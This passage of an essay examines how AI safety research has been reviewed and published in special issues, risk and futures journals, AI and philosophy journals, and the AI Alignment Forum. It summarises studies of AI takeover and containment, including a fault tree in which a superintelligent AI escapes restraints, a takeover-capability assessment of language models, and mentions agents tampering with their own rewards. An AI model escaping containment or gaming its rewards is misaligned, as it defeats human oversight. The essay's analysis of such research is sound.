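Several people contributed to more than one of these issues. Yampolskiy wrote for the consciousness journal, the Oxford issue and *Physica Scripta*, then edited and wrote for *Informatica*. Sotala wrote for the last three of these. Goertzel contributed to Awret's issue and advised him on it. Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anders Sandberg helped run the Oxford conference and published in the issue that came out of it. In their paper on oracles, Armstrong and colleagues thanked Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson, who had both written for Awret, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

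None of this means the reviewing was dishonest. Double-blind review at Oxford rejected 28 of 39 submissions. But hiding names works poorly when researchers have all seen each other's drafts, and people who share an assumption are unlikely to challenge it. Informatica's *Special Issue* (2017) states the journal's rule that at least two referees from outside the author's country must accept a paper, but this helps little when a small community spans several countries.

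Awret's issues had the best protection against this problem because he published the critics. Greenfield, McDermott and Aleksander had no stake in the field's success, and readers could judge their signed objections, whereas an anonymous referee's doubts usually go unpublished. However, a commentary doesn't force an author to change anything, as a determined reviewer can.

Early citation counts give the special-issue format little support. As of June 9, 2015, about fourteen months after most of the papers went online, the contents page of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*'s 2014 special issue listed two citations each for two of the nine papers and one each for the other seven. Müller's editorial cites all nine, so it may well be the source of the single citation for those seven. Fourteen months is a short time to collect citations, and the journal was not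 widely cited in any case. Its 2013 impact factor was 0.527, which means that articles from the previous two years received an average of about half a citation each that year.

Page views are more lopsided. Omohundro's article had 17,559, over four-fifths of the total for all nine papers. The median paper had 194, and Goertzel's had 52. Omohundro's article also had by far the highest online attention score, so most of its readers probably did not find it by browsing the journal.

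The evidence for *Physica Scripta* is weaker. In late 2019 the survey's page showed three recent citations, one from another paper by Yampolskiy. Authors also did not need the journal version to cite the survey, since Müller had already cited the 2013 report in his editorial.

Few machine learning researchers are likely to have followed any of these journals, because their field published mainly at conferences. A few contributed to them, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who wrote for Awret's first issue. By 2017, technical safety research was developing outside these journals. Carey and colleagues cited a MIRI technical report and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an arXiv preprint, as its main agendas.

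Guest editors continued to produce special issues after 2017. Yampolskiy edited another collection, *Artificial Superintelligence*, in 2019, with papers by himself and by Watson. *Philosophical Studies* later devoted an issue to AI safety.

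## Risk analysis, futures and policy journals, 2013–2026

Some journals already published work on nuclear accidents and the distant future, and their editors knew people who could review arguments about disasters that had never happened. The *Informatica* editors were therefore only partly right to complain that this research had no natural home. Baum and Tonn (2015), introducing a special issue of *Futures*, wrote that researchers increasingly studied supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war and global warming as one field, because each could end civilization. Researchers could add AI to that list without having to persuade a machine learning conference that it belonged.

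Three journals published much of this work. *Global Policy* is for academics and practitioners, and its articles include a list of policy implications. *Futures* deals with long-term possibilities. *Risk Analysis*, the journal of the Society for Risk Analysis, covers methods for estimating and managing hazards, and many of its papers are about contaminated food, chemicals or storms.

### Bostrom in *Global Policy*

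Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, discusses risks that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. He argues that on many moral theories even a small reduction in these risks has enormous expected value. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lives for a century, there could be 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom therefore recommends a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

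A referee trained in ethics or economics can examine most of this argument, including whether people who may never exist should count as much as people alive now and whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities. But using the argument to guide a decision about AI also requires knowing whether a given project would lower or raise the risk. That depends on how AI systems work, which a policy referee is unlikely to know.

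In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what would happen if a future invention made mass destruction easy. For example, home biology kits might let anyone with basic training kill millions. He hypothesized that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited means of governing itself, and people have widely varying motives. Stabilizing such a world would take far more preventive policing and global governance, so the hypothesis bears on whether mass surveillance could be worth its dangers.

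The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He granted that Bostrom had not claimed our world is vulnerable, but said that many people in technology believed it was becoming so. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, poison, hacking or anything else. He also worried that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy, as they are for law. The missing data weakens the case for acting on the hypothesis now, although it doesn't refute a hypothesis about what future technology might do. A referee for a policy journal could have pressed the point about acting now.

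### Special issues and a survey in *Futures*

*Futures* published an issue on human extinction in 2009. Baum and Tonn's 2015 issue contained 11 articles. It was meant to be more practical than earlier collections, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*.

Adrian Currie edited another collection in 2018. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) lists fifteen papers in it, many of which began as talks at its 2016 conference. They cover how to classify catastrophes, how to communicate about them, and what anyone can know about them. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thank the referees for constructive feedback.

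The small community from the earlier AGI issues also published in these journals. Olle Häggström and Catherine Rhodes edited ten papers on existential risk for *Foresight*, another futures journal. One paper had fourteen authors, including Häggström, Baum, Armstrong, Sotala and Yampolskiy.

For *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence* (2023), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey surveyed experts from the public and private sectors about how likely various AI developments were and how much they would matter, then used the answers to compare possible futures. Reviewers for a futures journal can judge whether the researchers chose the experts sensibly and asked them clear questions, but not whether the experts are right, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their answers against.

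### A fault tree, with numbers

Engineers have long used fault trees to study nuclear power plants. They put the accident they fear at the top of a diagram and work downward through the events that could produce it. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applied this method to AI. It is the best-known risk analysis of this kind, and its final version appeared in 2017 in an AI journal, the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which had published the Oxford conference issue. In the paper's scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions.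 Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain, so the numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A self-improving AI could become superintelligent | 0.8 |
| Someone builds a seed AI | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 0.5 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
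| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 0.9 |

If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 9.7%.

Some of these conditions have their own branches. Containment, for example, includes limits on self-improvement and measures that restrain an AI once it is superintelligent. The second kind fails if the developers use no such measures or if the AI escapes them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they use none, and a 60% chance of escape if they use some. The chance of failure is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the limits on self-improvement fail with probability 0.75, the chance that both kinds of containment fail is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the figure in the table.

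In their accepted manuscript, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the restraints on a superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they say that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. The second version must be right, since a superintelligent AI that remains contained has not gained control. With an OR gate, the chance that containment fails would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95, and the total would rise from 9.7% to 15.4%. A careful referee could find this slip without knowing how to train a neural network. Two anonymous reviewers and eleven named readers, including Omohundro, Sotala and Yudkowsky, had commented on an earlier draft.

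Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use for the attempts to make the AI's goals safe, so they drew one labeled "AND/OR?". Developers can build in safety measures before the AI starts improving itself, or they can train it toward safe goals while it improves. If either approach would be enough, both must fail for the goals to be unsafe, so the gate should be AND. If safety requires both approaches, one failure is enough, so the gate should be OR. If each approach fails independently with probability 0.5, the AND gate gives 0.25 and the OR gate gives 0.75, which makes the total 4.9% or 14.6%. This threefold difference comes entirely from not knowing what safety requires. Someone who thinks the two gates are equally likely can average 0.25 and 0.75 to get the 0.5 in the table.

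All these totals assume that the failures are independent, which is doubtful because one cause can produce several failures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that rival companies race to build the seed AI. In a race, containment fails with probability 0.9 and the attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.8. Without a race, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, as in the table, but the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.39, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.30. This raises the total to 12.6%.

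The effect could be larger. The total would be 16.2% if containment failed every time the attempts at safe goals failed, and 3.2% if the two failures coincided as rarely as these probabilities allow. So someone could accept all six numbers and still arrive at any total in that range.

A specialist in risk analysis would routinely ask about dependence, which is an advantage of sending such a paper to one. But they have no particular way to tell whether 0.6 is a reasonable chance that containment fails, and they may also miss a problem with the choice of scenario. Barrett and Baum's tree is built around an AI that improves itself, so it fits poorly with a future in which people gradually hand over the economy to many AI systems and then can't take it back.

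### Language models and auditors in *Risk Analysis*

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, considered both routes for real AI systems rather than hypothetical ones. He took from earlier theoretical work seven characteristics that an AI might need for a catastrophic takeover. Six are capabilities, such as strategic planning, hacking, manipulating people and improving its own intelligence, and the seventh is having dangerous goals. His simplified equation multiplies the probability of takeover, given the six capabilities, by the probability that the takeover is catastrophic, which depends on the goals. He compared the list with what researchers had observed in language models of the GPT-4 era and concluded that the models' capabilities seemed to fall well short. He recommended watching for changes and regulating more aggressively if warning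 signs appeared.

Baum acknowledged that his evidence was weak and that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. Developers had not disclosed everything about their models, nobody fully understood the models' inner workings, and much of the research on them had not been peer reviewed. Reviewing Baum's article could not make up for this unless the referees also checked the experiments he relied on. He deliberately left out details that might help someone build a dangerous system, which is sensible but gives referees and readers less to check.

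*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) had a subject better suited to the journal's reviewers. It starts from an ordinary problem of corporate governance. Board members must oversee risk, but they work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal audit team reports directly to the board. When the company's risk officer says that a model is safe enough to release, the auditors can tell the board how far to trust the method behind that judgment. Schuett argues that such a team could find ineffective safety practices and give whistleblowers someone to report to. He also warns that it would add friction, that senior managers could capture it, and that it would be only as good as its members.

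Researchers have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention at other companies, and a referee can check whether Schuett reports those studies fairly. He found no study of internal audit at frontier AI developers, the companies building the most advanced models, so his case depends on whether those findings apply to them. Some of his technical premises are disputed, such as the claim that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably as models grow. His argument doesn't depend heavily on that claim, because a board would need honest information about predictable dangers too.

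*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that scientists have no stable consensus about frontier AI, and that developers' new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. These problems make the advice to adopt existing best practices harder to follow. Auditors normally compare a company with a standard, but most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems.

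In April 2025, *Risk Analysis* included Baum's article in a special issue on AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, introduces the issue's fourteen papers, of which only Baum's is about takeover. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's paper is close to alignment, since she asks what happens when an AI system recommends decisions that don't match the user's attitude to risk. Other papers cover the reliability of image recognition under attack and a swarm of ten robots that looks after people's belongings in a cloakroom. A *Second Volume of the Special Issue* followed in March 2026.

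### How much the review is worth

Peer review has not kept speculation out of the wider literature. Jascha Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a notice of their article, they found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and hardly any work that considered the politics, companies and infrastructure behind AI. Computer scientists and some analytical philosophers dominated the sample, while critics seemed to publish in venues not covered by the two databases searched. Bareis and colleagues want more attention to how society uses AI and less to worst cases, so they were not neutral judges of what counts as unsubstantiated. Their sample also came from many venues, so it doesn't show how common such claims are in these three journals. Still, if critics publish elsewhere, editors will have trouble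 finding them as referees.

They particularly object to calculations that treat the future as computable. That complaint would be fair if someone presented 9.7% as a forecast, but it applies less to Barrett and Baum's tree without numbers, which shows where people disagree and which disagreements matter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing analyses of AI catastrophe are hard to use directly for choosing between safety measures or setting limits on acceptable risk.

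### Delays, and use by policymakers

Schuett first posted his paper in May 2023, and *Risk Analysis* published it about 17 months later, on October 21, 2024. By then he had updated it to mention GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not exist in May 2023. Kilian and colleagues posted their paper on November 6, 2022, nine months before it appeared in *Futures*. The Next Web covered Bostrom's vulnerable world paper in April 2019, in *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019), five months before *Global Policy* published the paper.

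A special issue can be faster. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Call for Papers for a Special Issue of Risk Analysis*, for an issue on emergency response, set a deadline of July 31, 2024, with reviews due to finish that December and publication planned for early 2025. But reviewing alone would take about as long as the whole NeurIPS process. Delay does little harm to an argument about company boards, especially when a preprint is available, but it matters more for a claim like Baum's about what current models can do. His manuscript was ready in July 2024, and new models appeared in the nine months before the special issue came out.

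Evidence that policymakers used these articles is thin. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) produced a policy report on existential risk and chose its three recommendations from more than 100 proposals with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. Those policymakers were willing to work with Bostrom's institute, but they may never have read his articles. A follow-up to Schuett's paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), argues that internal audit would help companies meet their duty to assess systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This doesn't show that the code's drafters relied on Schuett.

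In at least one case, government clearly influenced what the journal published. A 2023 US executive order called for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risks. In the December 2025 issue (contents listed in Tsinghua University's *Risk Analysis*, 2025), Matthew Walsh offered two frameworks for this assessment, one quantitative and one qualitative, and tried them on made-up scenarios.

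## Safety work in the established AI journals, and why there is so little, 2015–2026

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), *Artificial Intelligence* and *ACM Computing Surveys* have published little safety research, even though their editors, unlike those at *Futures* or *Risk Analysis*, know people who can check claims about AI. Much of the safety research they did publish was too long or too unusual for a conference.

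### Surveys and long theory papers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), a 44-page paper in JMLR, reviews methods for problems in which the program must also perform acceptably or respect safety constraints during learning, afterward, or both.

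García and Fernández divide the methods into two groups. Methods in the first group change what the program maximizes. Suppose one policy for flying a model helicopter earns 100 points on 99 flights out of 100 and crashes on the other, losing 1,000 points. Another policy earns 80 points every time. The risky policy averages 89 points, so an ordinary learner chooses it. A learner that maximizes its worst result, or that must keep the chance of a crash below one in a thousand, chooses the steady one.

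But even a program that ends up with the steady policy may crash several helicopters while learning it. Methods in the second group therefore change how the program explores, for example by giving it outside knowledge. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier JAIR paper by García and Fernández, introduced an algorithm that starts from robust but mediocre behavior and improves it safely. They tested it on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

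This work is mainly about accidents during learning. In 2025 JMLR published *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which is closer to current alignment research. It is about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. *Causal Abstraction* sets out a theory of what claims about this process mean and when they are true. Roughly, if someone changes the network's internal activity, the output should change as the claim predicts. For example, a researcher might claim that a network trained to add three numbers adds the first two and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The researcher then replaces the activity that supposedly stores 1 + 2 with the corresponding activity from a run in which the first two numbers were 4 and 5. If the claim is right, the network should now output 12.

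JAIR published two papers by Katja Grace and colleagues that surveyed AI researchers' opinions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) drew responses from 352 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) again found a median of 5%, among 2,778 respondents. About four-fifths of those contacted for the first survey did not reply, so its respondents may not represent the field.

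*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A program trained to steer toward a target qualifies if training it with the controls reversed would have taught it to steer the other way, while a rock rolling downhill does not qualify because it would not adapt. The paper turns this definition into a procedure for finding the agents in a system by experiment, which could help determine whether a trained model has goals.

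*ACM Computing Surveys* publishes only surveys, including one in 2023 on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. In October 2025 it published a survey of alignment by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, who had posted the first version two years earlier. They separate forward alignment (training a system to have the right goals) from backward alignment (checking the system afterward and governing its use).

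### A proof that no program can recognize every harmful one

JAIR also published a theorem about the limits of controlling AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues ask whether one program could check any other program and block it if it would harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this correctly for every program and input. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

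Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that runs on an input *D*, which describes the state of the world. The *harming problem* is to decide, for any *R* and *D*, whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. Suppose a program called Harm could solve it, always finishing with a correct yes or no. Then someone could take any *T* and *I* and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

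1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. If *T* finishes, do something that harms humans.

The proof assumes that step 1 is harmless in itself, perhaps because it happens inside a simulation. HaltHarm reaches step 2, and harms people, exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so anyone could solve the halting problem by running Harm on HaltHarm. Since Turing proved that this is impossible, Harm cannot exist. Perfect containment is also impossible, because a program that blocked every harmful program and allowed every harmless one would have to solve the harming problem.

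The proof works, but it supports much less than the title claims. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker could instead approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest, including many that would have done no damage. Developers could also restrict themselves to designs that are easy to check, or stop every program after a fixed number of steps so that halting is never in question. The proof also doesn't depend on *R* being intelligent. It applies equally to whether a word processor will ever delete a file, and that limit doesn't prevent people from using word processors.

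The theorem doesn't show whether anyone can check the kinds of system that companies build and still get useful work out of them, which is what matters in practice. Any theoretical computer scientist could referee the proof, but one who also knew the alignment literature would have been more likely to object to the title.

### What the counts include

Two counts give some idea of how much safety research passes through review, although both combine journal articles with other papers.

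Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus on November 1, 2023, for their review *AI Safety for Everyone* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After they dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied too narrowly to one use, 383 remained.

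*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article about the review, describes all 383 papers as peer-reviewed and lists their sources as leading computer science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and safety engineering outlets. The review itself describes them as "primarily" peer-reviewed, because following references also brought in preprints. At least three of the 11 starting papers were preprints, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the survey of machine unlearning was one of the few from a journal.

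Much of this literature is about reliability. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data or distorted images that a classifier gets wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that rewrite themselves or tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing human extinction and continues an older tradition of engineering. A great deal of such work does exist, but their method made that result more likely because they left out online forums and most preprints, where people worried about extinction did much of their writing. They acknowledge the omission and urge caution in interpreting the findings.

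Riedel and Deibel, by contrast, counted only papers motivated by concern about the safety of "transformative" AI, and excluded any that someone would probably have written anyway. They would probably have excluded García and Fernández's survey. For 2016 to 2020, they aimed to include everything in a traditional format from 17 organizations with a safety focus, among them MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and found about 360 items, including journal articles, conference papers, books, theses, institutional reports and unreviewed preprints.

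Their count of technical safety papers from all organizations, including those without a safety focus, fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, while their count of blog posts and similar items rose from 125 to 161. They warned against reading much into this, because they gathered blog posts haphazardly and a post usually contains less research than a paper. They could not explain the fall in papers, but suspected they had missed some recent ones.

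Both totals would overstate the number of safety papers in journals. Many of the 383 come from conferences, and many have little to do with alignment. The 360 also exclude journal papers by authors who worked outside the 17 organizations.

### Why researchers went elsewhere

People usually attribute the shortage of safety work in these journals to slow publication. García and Fernández submitted their survey to JMLR in December 2013 and revised it by November 2014. JMLR published it in August 2015, twenty months after submission.

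Researchers argued about the slowness of journals in 2021 under the forum post *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. One critic said that journal papers were often a year or more out of date when they appeared. The post's writer replied that in small fields where everyone uses arXiv, papers are old news by the time of the conference too. That seems right about spreading results, but delays do more harm to authors who need an acceptance soon.

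Authors who wanted a credential could get one from a conference. A commenter on the post listed the conferences NeurIPS and AAAI alongside the journals JMLR and JAIR as places that certified a safety paper. The post's writer said that computer science recruiters basically cared only about conference papers, and perhaps about seeing at least one journal paper. If NeurIPS gives the same credit in about twenty weeks, a journal becomes attractive only when a paper is a poor fit for NeurIPS. This probably explains the shortage of safety papers in journals better than speed alone, because it also explains why long surveys and studies of expert opinion are so prominent among the papers that did reach journals.

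Employers weren't asking for journal articles either. According to the post, none of the big alignment institutions explicitly pushed its researchers to publish, and MIRI kept its research private unless it had a reason to release it. The post's writer was glad of this, since it protected the field from the pressure academics face to publish for its own sake. But it also meant that few researchers had an employer who would value months spent on a referee's requests.

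Conferences also had an advantage in finding reviewers. The same commenter said that several had introduced keywords for AI safety, and that authors whose papers were accepted would review under those keywords the next time. The commenter estimated that there had been about ten such papers the previous year, and thought safety authors could now expect reviewers who were, on average, neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. Journal editors can also recruit past authors, but an editor who has published only one alignment paper has very few to ask.

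Reviewers who are sympathetic to safety work are not necessarily experts in it, however. The post's writer expected most conference reviewers to judge a paper by its short-term relevance to machine learning and to ignore the broader questions about alignment. Some papers were hard to publish almost anywhere. The examples in the discussion were *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on trained systems that pursue goals of their own; *Logical Induction*, on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements; and *AI Safety via Debate*, which proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The commenter agreed that such papers were very hard to publish and that researchers felt some pressure to write more conventional ones, but considered this acceptable in return for belonging to a prestigious field.

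Philosophical work is even harder to place in a journal. A commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon* argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and lack both foundational concepts and data. The commenter admitted that reviewers would find very speculative philosophy especially hard to judge.

Another participant in the 2021 discussion thought the mismatch was permanent. On this view, researchers worried about existential risk often choose a subject because it is important and academics neglect it, partly because it carries little prestige. Once the subject becomes respectable, those researchers and their funders move on to another neglected one. Academic journals would therefore always be offering prestige to people who had deliberately chosen work without it. This argument overstates how readily researchers change subjects, since safety researchers kept working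 on interpretability after it became respectable.

A journal devoted to alignment might have solved the problem of fit, but it would have started with no reputation. One commenter had heard safety researchers say that a paper published at "AGI", a specialist venue, was probably not worth reading, or that work could be sent there if it failed to get into a "real conference". The commenter who had listed the prestigious venues estimated that only about two great papers a year could not get into a top AI journal, and wanted to wait until there were more than 20 before starting an alignment journal. This was one person's guess, and it could not include papers that people never wrote because they expected no journal to take them.

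### The Alignment Forum's case against a journal

Many safety researchers already had an outlet without referees, the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research run by the team behind LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, the site opened in a test version in July 2018 and launched officially on October 29, replacing an earlier forum for research on the theory of agents.

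The AI Alignment Forum's developers, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, wrote in its launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. They thought an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and so help the field agree on standards and methods.

Between 50 and 100 researchers could post and comment directly on the AI Alignment Forum. Everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could respond, and members could promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. The Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* describes readers' votes on posts as a distributed rating of quality, in effect a kind of peer review, and lists immediate publication and easy linking as further advantages over journals.

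A LessWrong post from the year before, *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review*, explains why a system like this might choose papers better than referees do. On a forum, specialists can see all the unfiltered work in their area, and only one of them needs to notice a promising idea and point it out to everyone else. A journal can reject a good paper because the editor happened to pick two referees who missed its value. Forum comments are also public, so careless critics risk embarrassment that anonymous referees avoid.

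Several readers disagreed. One said that academics had given up on sorting out cranks because it takes so much effort. Another had published an article that improved greatly because two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The journal had required each reviewer to look for flaws and write a couple of pages, and this reader thought the same people might have ignored the article if it had only appeared online. A third, a well-known LessWrong contributor, said that posting an idea and getting no response was very discouraging, and guessed that it was worse for people with less standing.

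The main weakness of the founders' argument, raised in these replies, is that a forum can be faster than a journal for every post but is more comprehensive only for posts that people choose to discuss. Before the launch, the developers asked the invited researchers how much they expected to write. The 34 who answered predicted a combined 3.2 comments and 0.99 posts a day, or roughly three comments per post. Other members would add some, but many comments are only a sentence or two long, and popular posts attract far more than their share. Two or three referees' reports would often contain more criticism than the comments on a post.

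*An alignment journal features and policies*, by the founders of the Alignment journal, makes this objection. It grants that online publication is extremely fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but calls the feedback "extremely uneven" and says that anything short of the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. *An Alignment Journal*, the founders' first announcement, adds that trends and hype can draw attention to the wrong papers. The founders were recruiting for a rival kind of outlet, but forum users had described the same problem. One commenter in the 2021 discussion often went months without reading the Alignment Forum because it was distracting, and then had little motivation to comment on two-month-old posts.

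Journal review is not always thorough either. A physicist in the discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* had received only one useful referee comment across several papers, and it pointed out a typo in an equation. Another participant argued that academic review is mainly quality control, and that the most valuable feedback, such as a suggestion to combine one person's idea with another's, is more likely to come from informal discussion. The post's writer agreed that informal feedback could be excellent, but said that knowledgeable people reviewed this kind of research only in private Google documents. Authors with the right friends could benefit from those reviews, but readers could not see the reviewers' objections.

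## Philosophy and ethics journals, 2019–2026

Researchers can send philosophy journals the conceptual papers on alignment that machine learning reviewers often find hard to judge. A philosophy paper usually defends a single argument at length and seldom contains an experiment, so referees concentrate on whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether there are counterexamples. They have less practice weighing evidence. The best-known journals reject nearly all submissions.

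### Few acceptances and long waits

In the first half of 2025, the *Journal of Philosophy* received 403 papers and accepted one. Daily Nous publicized the figures in *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) and added a correction the next day. The count left out papers from 2024 that the journal accepted in 2025, which made the acceptance rate look lower than it was. The editors had desk-rejected 192 papers after an average of 17 days, rejected 63 with comments after 77 days, and requested revisions to nine after 90 days. Another 108 papers were still waiting for a decision. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who commented on the post, expected the journal to eventually accept about nine papers, or about 3% of the 295 that were no longer waiting.

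The 2023–2024 survey by PJIP, a project that collects data on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals, not far below NeurIPS's 24.5%. But *Ethics* accepted only 1.5% of submissions and the *Philosophical Review* 2.2%. Acceptance rates also depend on how many people submit. The *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* accepted 61% of 42 papers in 2021 and about 16% of 88 in 2025, according to its *Acceptance rates and review time*. In 2024, its first decisions took an average of 80 days, not counting desk rejections.

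The editors of the Journal of Philosophy return any paper over 12,000 words because monthly issues ordinarily contain only 56 or 60 pages, according to the journal's *Memo to Authors* (2024). In January 2026 the journal stopped taking new papers until August so that it could work through a backlog of accepted papers.

Authors' reports suggest longer waits but are less reliable. The APA Survey, where philosophers record what happened to their submissions, gives average response times of 7.7 months for the *Journal of Philosophy* and 4.2 months for *Philosophical Studies*. It also gives the *Journal of Philosophy* an acceptance rate of 21.55%, several times what the journal's own figures imply, presumably because people report acceptances more often than rejections.

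Kenny Easwaran, another reader of the Daily Nous post, liked to think that as a referee he would have told W. V. Quine to shorten most of "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" because its last section was the eye-opening one. But he added that people find arguments easier to engage with, for better and for worse. This preference suits a proof about AI, but it is less helpful for a paper that mainly offers a new way of looking at the problem, or one that relies on disputed facts about how developers train their models.

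### Decision theory from MIRI

These referees did accept some of MIRI's research. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus" by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares of MIRI. The title refers to an old puzzle in which a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death, whose predictions are very reliable, has already written down the city where they will meet. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo.

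Under causal decision theory, one of the two leading accounts of rational choice, the man should compare what each action would cause, given whatever Death has already written. If he decides to flee, he has reason to think that Death wrote "Aleppo", so he should stay, but if he decides to stay, the same reasoning implies that he should flee. Levinstein and Soares defend *functional decision theory*, under which he should consider what would happen if his way of making decisions produced one answer or the other. Death's prediction depends on that same way of making decisions, so it would change too. The man will meet Death wherever he goes, so he might as well stay and save the cost of the journey.

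The puzzle is more realistic for AI than for people, because someone who can read a program may be able to predict what it will do. The theory's main difficulty is explaining what it means to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an answer it does not give, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Philosophers can debate this without knowing how neural networks are trained, which probably made the paper easier to referee than most alignment research.

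### The *Philosophical Studies* issue

In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, advertised a call for papers for a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, with submissions due by November 1. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists the guest editors as Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher. The issue appeared in 2025, and the Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in it. They fill nearly 600 pages, and their topics range from lie detectors for language models to whether keeping AI systems safe conflicts with treating them well.

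The Center had close ties to the issue. Its *About Us* page lists Hendrycks as its founder, and Kirk-Giannini held a 2023 fellowship that the Center ran to draw philosophers into AI safety. The Center lists the issue among the fellows' achievements, and seven of the 22 first authors appear in the fellowship's news. In the opening article, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people should judge efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits instead of arbitrarily restricting what counts as AI safety. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow thanks both guest editors for conversations or feedback.

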